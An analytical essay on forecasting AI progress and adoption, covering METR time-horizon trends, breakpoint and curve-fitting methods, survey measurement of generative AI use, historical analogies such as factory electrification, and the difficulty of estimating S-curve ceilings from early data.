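To see what the choice of window does to a forecast, take Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on its release date, 24 November 2025, and ask when the horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours. That is 31 times as long, or five doublings, so the date is

24 November 2025 + 5d

where d is the doubling time.

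| Doubling time | Horizon on 5 February 2026 | Horizon on 7 April 2026 | Horizon on 31 December 2026 | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 6.9 hours | 8.6 hours | 22 hours | July 2028 |
| 131 days | 7.8 hours | 10.8 hours | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| 89 days | 9.4 hours | 15.1 hours | 122 hours | February 2027 |

These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because each assumes that one rate continues unchanged. The first two dates in the table are the release dates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, so they allow a partial check of the trends. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported in May that Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours. Both figures are above the fastest of the three trends.

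These measurements are too uncertain to strongly support the 89-day doubling, though they appear to. In March 2026, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three predictions for February. Without METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, close to what the slowest trend predicts. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. Mythos Preview is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

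The forecasts for the end of 2026 are even harder to check, because the lowest of them, 22 hours, is already above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had to choose between the trends in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours, still below the 45 hours that the post-2023 rate gives. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her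 forecast was much too conservative.

A forecast from *Think Fast* was also too low. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, its median prediction was that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all of the tasks. Astra may also be an exception, as AlphaGo Zero was for training compute, so this miss doesn't prove that the earlier trend was too slow.

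### Letting the data choose the breakpoint

The kind of computer search that Epoch AI used to find a breakpoint in training compute also works for capability. The usual tool is a piecewise line:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the capability score (or the logarithm of the time horizon), t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before τ and b + c after it. The computer tries many values of τ and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

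A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since c can be zero. The bend therefore has to improve the fit by more than chance would. A common test is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The curve with the lower BIC wins. The first term rewards a close fit, and the second charges ln n for each parameter.

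Epoch AI applied this method to the ECI scores of 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 5,000 candidate dates for the bend, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The better fit lowered the BIC by about 9, while the two extra parameters, c and τ, raised it by 2 × ln 17, or 5.7, so the bent line's BIC was 3.4 lower than the straight line's.

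According to Epoch AI, this margin makes the data 5.7 times as likely under a bent line as under a straight one. Someone who thought both equally plausible beforehand should now favour the bend by 5.7 to one, but someone who had favoured a straight line by four to one should now favour the bend by only 1.4 to one.

Resampling shows how much the result depends on a few models. Epoch AI drew 2,000 random datasets of the same size from the original data, allowing repeats, and fitted both lines to each. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. The date of the change was less certain than the change itself, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The increase in speed ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

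An informal reanalysis of METR's horizons repeated the same kind of fit a few thousand times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024, and half of the results fell between late February and early May. One in twenty fell at the beginning of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI also found a break in METR's data, but dated it to October 2024 and measured a speedup of only 40%.

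OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, between these two dates. Developers train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. A break in October fits the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration, but a break in April would predate their release.

The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the bend in METR's chart, even if models were crossing that stretch in 2024, because METR's method doesn't allow for it. METR's published horizons closely follow the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated, so the bend in the horizons implies a bend in those abilities too.

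### Eight curves and four measures

The BIC compares curves on the data used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a harder test of how well each curve would have predicted the results of later models. It used four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

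| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or one with a bend if the BIC favours it | A new pace from some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
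| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at t₀ |

The curves describe the logarithm of the time horizon, so a single straight line means exponential growth in minutes, and an exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Five of the eight curves can only accelerate, and none levels off at a ceiling as an S-curve would, so the study compares only steady progress with faster progress.

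Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. It first fitted each curve only to the early models (up to January 2024 for METR's horizons and June 2024 for ECI) and predicted the scores of the later ones. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curve and predicting again after each. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

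A company that releases many small upgrades could seem to be progressing faster, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave each day a value, either the record at the time or a point on a line between successive records. Epoch AI also left out single models or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would fit the data best, and its main conclusions held across all these variations.

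In data from 2023 onwards, Epoch AI found strong evidence that ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had accelerated rather than followed a single line. Across the three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. But on any one measure, several of the accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

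A single line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. Models on this benchmark have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect anything but a large change.

Testing curves on unseen data guards against choosing one that bends to fit every point, but not against choosing the candidates with hindsight. In January 2024 nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had come out. The three measures that accelerated also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch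 AI cautions that the acceleration may be less general than its headline numbers suggest.

### Two ways of splitting the ECI trend

In September 2026, Epoch AI applied the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models to newer ECI data. The best score rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. For reasoning models, it rose by 14 points a year, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The earlier analysis, with its breakpoint in April 2024, had given rates of about 8 and 15 points a year.

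The two results differ partly because the earlier analysis began in December 2021 and partly because its two lines had to meet at the breakpoint. In the reasoning split, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the other line on 12 September 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. When the lines have to meet, some of this one-off jump is counted as part of the slope.

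Epoch AI's scores also show that the non-reasoning models improved unevenly. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no other non-reasoning model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year therefore covers a year of almost no progress and a year of progress almost as fast as that of the reasoning models. The early scores are uncertain (GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130), but the pattern is consistent with a breakpoint in spring 2024, before o1-preview was released.

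Reasoning models therefore can't be the whole explanation, though reinforcement learning might still be. Some observers suspect that Anthropic already relied on it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024 that was unusually good at programming. Developers have published too little about their training methods to confirm this.

### Whether the faster pace will last

If reinforcement learning did cause the acceleration, the faster pace may be temporary. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on the main stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. It can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while its total compute roughly doubles, from 101 units to 200. Another hundredfold increase would require about fifty times as much total compute. After that, reinforcement learning can grow hardly any faster than total compute.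 The fast trend would then have come from growth from a low base, much as training compute for language models grew unusually fast while they were catching up.

In its notes on training compute, Epoch AI roughly estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, took about a tenth as much compute as the main stage of training. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, it assumes between a tenth as much and an equal amount. If the upper end is right, by mid-2025 xAI could no longer scale up reinforcement learning cheaply. Forecasters who reasoned this way in early 2026 expected growth to slow during 2026 or 2027, with time horizons again doubling about every seven months.

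Even a temporary acceleration permanently brings forward the dates at which AI reaches later capability levels. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven months, they would end up about ten times as long as they would have been. That extra growth would take two years at the slower rate, so AI would reach later levels about two years sooner, even if the old rate then returned.

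ECI scores showed no slowdown up to June 2026. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If the first period starts with o1, three months after o1-mini, its rate falls to 11.5 points a year, which makes a slowdown look even less likely. No model had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, but those twelve weeks are shorter than the gap between o1 and the next record. The scores are evidence against an early slowdown, but not against one in 2027.

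Some evidence points to a second acceleration instead. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

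80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR attributes about 80% of the increase in speed to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The cause affects how long the pace lasts, because the gains from scaling reinforcement learning from a low base run out, whereas better models could keep making research faster. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public report, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

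As in 2024, it is hard to tell a jump from a change of slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule this out.

Epoch AI's public scores show a similar speedup for Anthropic but not for the industry. Anthropic's best score rose by 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, and by 23 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. At its release, Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so part of Anthropic's later gain was catching up. The highest score from any company kept rising at just under 15 points a year.

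*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems judge research experiments compared with human experts, also found a break in the trend, in December 2025. It tried every release date with at least three models on either side, fitted separate lines before and after, and chose the date where the split most improved the fit. It repeated this search in each of 1,000 resamples, so the intervals around its doubling times reflect uncertainty about the date. This is better than treating the date as known, though searching for the best date still makes finding a break more likely.

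Benchmark trends may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can do inside the company with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's chart would imply. Some of the underlying figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

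Fitting METR's type of logistic curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, a rate between those METR found counting from 2019 and from 2023. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to just two points, and both 80% values lie far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported. If these estimates are roughly right, the length of task that agents could complete half the time grew much faster than the length they could complete reliably, and the doubling time depends on the chosen success rate as well as the starting year.

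## Adoption and the date from which it is counted

Measuring how long a technology has taken to spread requires a start date, and the possible dates can be decades apart because a technology may exist long before ordinary people can buy it. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) is the best-known comparison of generative AI with older technologies. It uses the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each round.

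The respondents come from a commercial panel of volunteers, so they are not a random sample. Bick and colleagues choose whom to invite so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and income, then weight the answers to match the government's monthly labour survey. After defining generative AI and naming a few products, they ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then ask about use outside the job. Anyone who says yes to either question counts as a user, however rarely they use it. In late 2024, nearly a fifth of users had not used it in the previous week. Other surveys gave similar results, including one by the Pew Research Center that recruited people by post and covered some without internet access.

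Bick and colleagues now publish two quarterly series. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share of working-age adults who use generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45% over the same period. Generative AI thus went from almost no users to 45% of working-age adults in the 21 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and gained another 17 percentage points in the next 21 months.

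### The first mass-market product

Bick and colleagues compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer (PC) and the internet, counting from what they took to be each technology's first mass-market product. They chose the IBM PC of August 1981 for the PC and ChatGPT for generative AI. For the internet they chose April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation retired its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. They say they chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

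By this count, the PC had reached 20% of adults by its third year and 70% by its 22nd. The internet reached 20% in its second year and 60% in its seventh. Generative AI reached about 40% within two years, according to the estimate available at the time, which made its adoption the fastest of the three.

Generative AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work, where 34% of adults used generative AI after two years and only 5% had used a PC after three. At work, the two were about equally common. In the 1980s a PC was an expensive purchase, while ChatGPT is free to anyone who already has a phone or computer.

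Bick and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year would add four years to the PC's adoption period. The table shows how long each technology took to reach 45% of Americans from three possible start dates. The figures for the internet and the PC are rough because they assume steady growth between surveys.

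| Technology | Year it reached 45% | From the first mass-market product | From an earlier product or technique | From an early form of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2024 | 2 years (ChatGPT, 2022) | 7 years (transformer, 2017) | 66 years (perceptron, an early neural network, 1958) |
| Internet | about 2000 | 5 years (commercial traffic, 1995) | 9 years (World Wide Web, 1991) | 31 years (Arpanet, 1969) |
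| PC | about 1994 | 13 years (IBM PC, 1981) | 17 years (Apple II, 1977) | 49 years (electronic computer, 1945) |

Generative AI ranks first in two of the columns and last in the third. It also ranks behind the internet if one counts generative AI from AlexNet in 2012 and the internet from the Web, which gives 12 years for generative AI and 9 for the internet. The surveys do not establish which inventions are comparable starting points.

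The product date is the sensible choice for predicting how fast the public takes up something already on sale, but choosing it involves hindsight. GitHub was selling Copilot, a programming assistant built on generative AI, several months before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT counts as the first mass-market product because so many people took it up, and Bick and colleagues justify using the IBM PC partly because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units. Counting from whichever product took off partly guarantees fast early growth. The older dates are suited to measuring how long a research breakthrough takes to reach the public.

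### How the question sets the baseline

The wording and order of a survey's questions can also change the result. Until August 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest. That month, Bick and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents first whether they used it. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in the online appendix to the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 88.4% of this group had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6% of the group that got the old order. Some people may have said no because they guessed it would shorten the survey.

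Bick and colleagues therefore raised their 2024 estimates by five or six points, bringing the overall figure for that year from 40% to 45%. Correcting for the order of the two questions also changed one of their conclusions. In the earlier version, generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, but the abstract of the journal version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, says it has spread faster.

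A change of wording had a much larger effect on the US Census Bureau's figures for firms. The bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023. It used to ask only about AI used in "producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it widened the question to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share of firms that reported using AI was about 10% under the old question in late 2025 and about 18% under the new one that November. By July 2026 it was 22%.

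On the new question alone, adoption rose by a little over a fifth in eight months, a pace at which it would double every 28 months. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have more than doubled in less than a year. The old question had shown 5.4% in February 2024, so the new wording raised the figure by nearly as large a factor as the year and a half or more of actual growth before the change.

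A plumber who writes advertisements with a chatbot uses AI in the business but not to fix pipes. A survey can reasonably ask about either kind of use, but comparing answers to different questions can mislead. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) points out that surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms had found the opposite. The main European survey had asked about uses such as marketing, which the old American question left out.

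Adoption estimates also depend on which firms respond and who answers for them. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use AI. The Census Bureau gives a firm with three employees the same weight as one with thirty thousand, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* indicates that larger firms are more likely to use AI. Adoption varies by industry too. In early May 2026, the rate was 19.8% nationally, 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. Employees can also use a chatbot that their employer hasn't adopted, which helps explain why 45% of workers use AI when about a fifth of firms do.

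Even surveys of workers disagree about how many use AI. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), found that half used AI at work in February 2026, while Bick and colleagues found 43% for the same month. The difference is about a year of growth in Bick and colleagues' series, so two people who read different polls could disagree by a year about how far adoption has come.

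### Breadth and depth

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or one in seven of the world's 8.3 billion people. Most people don't use it, yet

log₂(8.3 / 1.2) ≈ 2.8

so fewer than three doublings remain before the count would reach its ceiling, the world's population. OpenAI had reported 300 million weekly users in December 2024, which means the number doubled twice in 21 months. At that pace it would pass the world's population in early 2029. Growth has to slow before then, since the total includes infants and people without internet access. Even if only half of humanity could ever become users, that would remove just one doubling.

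The table compares how widely AI is used in the United States with two measures of how much each person uses it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the figures for weekly use and hours assisted, and Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives those for time saved.

| Measure | Late 2024 | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% | 1.4-fold |
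| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28% | 39% | 1.4-fold |
| Work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% | 1.5-fold |
| Work hours saved, as a share of all hours worked | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.5-fold |

AI adoption among Americans is more than halfway to its ceiling when measured by the number of users, but still near the start when measured by hours of use. Dividing the hours assisted by the number of weekly users suggests that the average user had AI's help for about 15% of the working week in 2024 and 16% in 2026. Roughly three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users, and the rest from heavier use.

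The figures for hours are rough, since respondents only say on how many days they used AI and choose a range for the time per day. Someone who works 40 hours, used AI on several days but not all five, and reports 15 to 60 minutes a day could have used it for as little as half an hour (two days at 15 minutes), or 1.3% of the week, or as much as four hours (four days at 60 minutes), or 10%. For November 2024, the lower and upper limits for all workers together were originally 1.3% and 5.4%.

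Generative AI use is also limited within occupations. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), nearly 14,000 workers each saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation, marked the ones they perform, and said which of those they use generative AI for. A summary by the same economists, published by the St. Louis Fed under the same title (2026), calls the result "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But a majority of the workers who perform a task use AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks, and the share does not exceed 70% for any task.

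People who have used generative AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues think workers who have learned to use it for one purpose find it easier to use for others. If so, each person's use will keep growing after the number of users levels off. But people who took it up early may have been the keenest to begin with, in which case later users would not expand their use in the same way.

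Nobody knows the ceiling for depth. The share of work hours assisted cannot exceed 100%, but that limit means little when an agent can work through the night without using any employee's time. Hours saved have no upper limit, because someone could do in one week what would otherwise take three. The survey would capture little of that saving, because its highest answer is "more than 4 additional hours". Revenue can also grow faster than the number of users. In the United States, the number of users has recently grown by about a fifth a year, far more slowly than Anthropic's revenue.

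Which ceiling matters depends partly on what sort of technology AI is. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast the light bulb with the dynamo. Light bulbs raised productivity growth as they spread, but the effect faded once the market was saturated. The dynamo, the generator that made electric power practical, had a longer-lasting effect. The share of people without AI is a fair guide to how much growth is left if AI resembles the light bulb, but a very poor one if it resembles the dynamo.

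### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David traced the dynamo's adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

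David's explanation concerns the layout of factories. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced only the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up light single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings, and an owner whose old plant still ran well had little reason to scrap it.

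David's explanation of why computers had not yet raised productivity also depends on a choice of start date. He matched Edison's lamp and power stations, from 1879 and 1881, with the memory chip and the microprocessor, from 1969 and 1970. This put computers in 1990 at the stage electricity had reached in 1900, with the gains still to come. Had he started from the electronic computer of 1945, computers in 1990 would have been at the stage electricity had reached in the mid-1920s, when the gains were already arriving. American productivity growth did pick up from about 1995, which favours his dates, but it slowed again after roughly a decade.

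The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply David's account to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new methods, making products, and the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Better models speed up the early stages, but the last stage depends on how fast people learn, companies reorganise, and hospitals or regulators gather enough evidence to trust a system where mistakes are dangerous. They expect that stage to take decades.

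Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that generative AI has spread unusually fast. They argue that it may well have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use. Someone who had paid for a PC in 1984 probably used it much more than someone who now opens a free chatbot once a week. The first version of the study by Bick and colleagues estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. No one can check the comparison with the PC, because the 1984 survey did not ask about hours.

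The share of hours assisted by AI in late 2024 is now estimated at 4.1%, above the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor used, and by May 2026 it had risen to 6.3%. At that rate, the share doubles about every three years. Electric motors went from 5% of factory power to 50% in twenty years, doubling about every six years. By this rough comparison, AI is spreading about twice as fast, although an hour in which someone consults a chatbot is hardly equivalent to an hour of a factory running on electricity.

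AI may spread faster, because people don't need new buildings to use a chatbot and the necessary computers and networks are already in place. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of 4.8 million academic publications from 1950 to 2024, found that generative AI spread through the sciences faster and more widely than two earlier waves of AI, deep learning and natural language processing. But scientists are unusually technical, and firms in general are adopting AI more slowly. According to the Economic Innovation Group, American businesses expected their rate of AI use to rise by about four percentage points over six months, and no sector expected a double-digit increase.

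In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but also with large gains arriving soon, since electricity had little effect on productivity when it supplied 5% of factory power.

A better test is whether an hour of AI use saves more time than it used to, as it should if firms are already rebuilding their work around AI, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. In the figures from Bick and colleagues, workers saved about a third of an hour for each hour of AI use in both late 2024 and May 2026. The four-hour limit on answers could be hiding larger savings among heavy users. For everyone else, the extra time saved seems to have come from using AI more, and there is little sign so far that reorganisation has made each hour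 of use more productive.

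## Whether an S-curve can be recognised before it bends

AI capability has no known ceiling, unlike the number of people who use AI. Forecasters who expect capability to level off have to take a ceiling from an outside source or estimate one from the data so far. The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where the curve will level off.

The logistic curve follows the equation

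dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

where x is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. In plain words, growth is proportional to the level already reached, multiplied by the share of the ceiling that is still unused. At 1% of the ceiling that share is 99%, so growth is almost exponential. At half the ceiling, the inflection point, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of r.

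Write E for the level the quantity would have reached if it had kept growing at its initial rate. The solution of the equation is then

x = E / (1 + E/K)

When E is a tenth of the ceiling, x is E/1.1, only 9% below the exponential. The percentage shortfall always equals the percentage of the ceiling that x has reached, so a curve at 20% of its ceiling is 20% below the exponential. The table applies the formula to a time horizon that starts at about an hour and initially doubles every 131 days, METR's figure for the doubling time since 2023.

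| Day | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 59 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 131 | 120 minutes | 118 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 262 | 240 minutes | 231 minutes | 171 minutes |
| 393 | 480 minutes | 444 minutes | 267 minutes |
| 524 | 960 minutes | 828 minutes | 369 minutes |

On day 0 the three horizons are within about five minutes of each other, although one will never exceed ten hours and another has no limit. METR can't measure horizons nearly that precisely. *How to game the METR plot* quotes METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors that large could hide the difference between the columns even on day 393.

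Combining many models gives a more precise growth rate, but probably not one precise enough to reveal an early slowdown. When the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, a doubling time that began at 131 days has lengthened to 146 days. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and the current doubling time would stay within that interval until the horizon reached 19% of its ceiling. Even this assumes that METR could measure the current doubling time as precisely as the average over three years.

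Researchers normally plot AI trends on logarithmic axes, which make the slowdown harder to spot. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) notes that a technology's market share, plotted this way, shows a kink only when the technology has almost saturated its market.

### Fitted curves that level off too soon

Noise is only part of the problem. In theory, three perfectly accurate measurements determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, because the curve has three parameters. But this works only if growth really is logistic, with a brake that tightens steadily from the start. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, replaced the factor (1 − x/K) with

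min(1, 2 − 2x/K)

This factor stays at 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero. The result is still an S-curve (or sigmoid), but its first half is exactly exponential. Sandberg and colleagues drew it for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and the curves coincided until they approached their ceilings. A forecaster with unlimited perfect measurements from the early part could not tell which of the four curves they came from.

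Something similar can happen in practice when the early data come from an unusual part of the population. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the two simulations, yet case numbers were the same for 18 days before they diverged sharply. Likewise, the first buyers of a new product may be enthusiasts whose behaviour doesn't show how many other people will want it.

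Another simulation repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cases so far as the epidemic grew. Until the epidemic reached its real inflection point, the fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast. The fitted ceiling also tended towards twice the current number of cases, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. Someone who relied on these fits would have repeatedly predicted that the epidemic was about to slow down.

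Forecasts of "peak oil" have a similar record. In 1956 M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, and world production between 1985 and 2000. World production kept growing, and forecasters kept predicting that the peak was near. They had plenty of data and good reason to believe in a limit, since oil is finite. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 forecast a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

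Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comprehensive set of Covid forecasts, and not every peak-oil forecaster fitted an S-curve directly, so the examples can't show how often S-curve forecasts fail. The simulations are better evidence because they show how the error arises even when the person fitting the curve isn't biased towards an early slowdown.

Modis, who used S-curves to argue against Kurzweil, warns in a section of the review *Forecasting* (2020) that any program will fit a curve that flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. He recommends trying several fits that weight the data differently and favouring the one with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that gives most weight to recent data.

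The advice corrects for a known bias, but it also lets a forecaster pick a convenient answer, and Modis says the choice needs good justification. He and a colleague ran 35,000 fits on simulated data and found that the uncertainty of the results depends on how noisy the data are and how much of the curve they cover. He reports that some researchers trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the curve reaches its midpoint.

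Estimates of the ceiling for solar power can be unreliable before growth reaches its midpoint. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell* (2019) explains that the standard model gives an infinite ceiling as long as a market grows at its initial exponential rate. In one country where growth had begun to weaken, the model gave a ceiling of about 3 gigawatts, which was close to the last observation and half the minimum official target. The paper dismisses this estimate as trivial and considers the ceiling adequately estimated only for Germany.

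### Taking the ceiling from outside the data

If forecasters know the ceiling, they have much less to estimate. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets the ceiling at the total number of passenger cars and estimates only the growth rate and the timing. That ceiling is reasonable because electric cars can't outnumber all cars. Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a quantity has passed a third of its ceiling, but they would trust it only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence. A forecaster who estimates the ceiling by fitting a curve to the data may believe the quantity has reached a third of its ceiling when it has reached only 3%.

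Without such evidence, a forecaster can at least show how much the forecast depends on the assumed ceiling. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) draws four curves for the number of accelerators, each with a different ceiling. If the accelerators available in 2014 met 90% of potential demand, supply would reach 95% of it by 2032. If they met 60%, supply would not reach 95% until 2046.

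Knowing the growth rate in advance may also help. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from the early part of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated the exercise 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. Both results look better than they should, because the researchers assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

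Nobody can give a range like that for AI time horizons. Physical and economic limits might suggest one, but METR's measurements contain no equivalent of the total number of cars.

### An S-curve for AI time horizons

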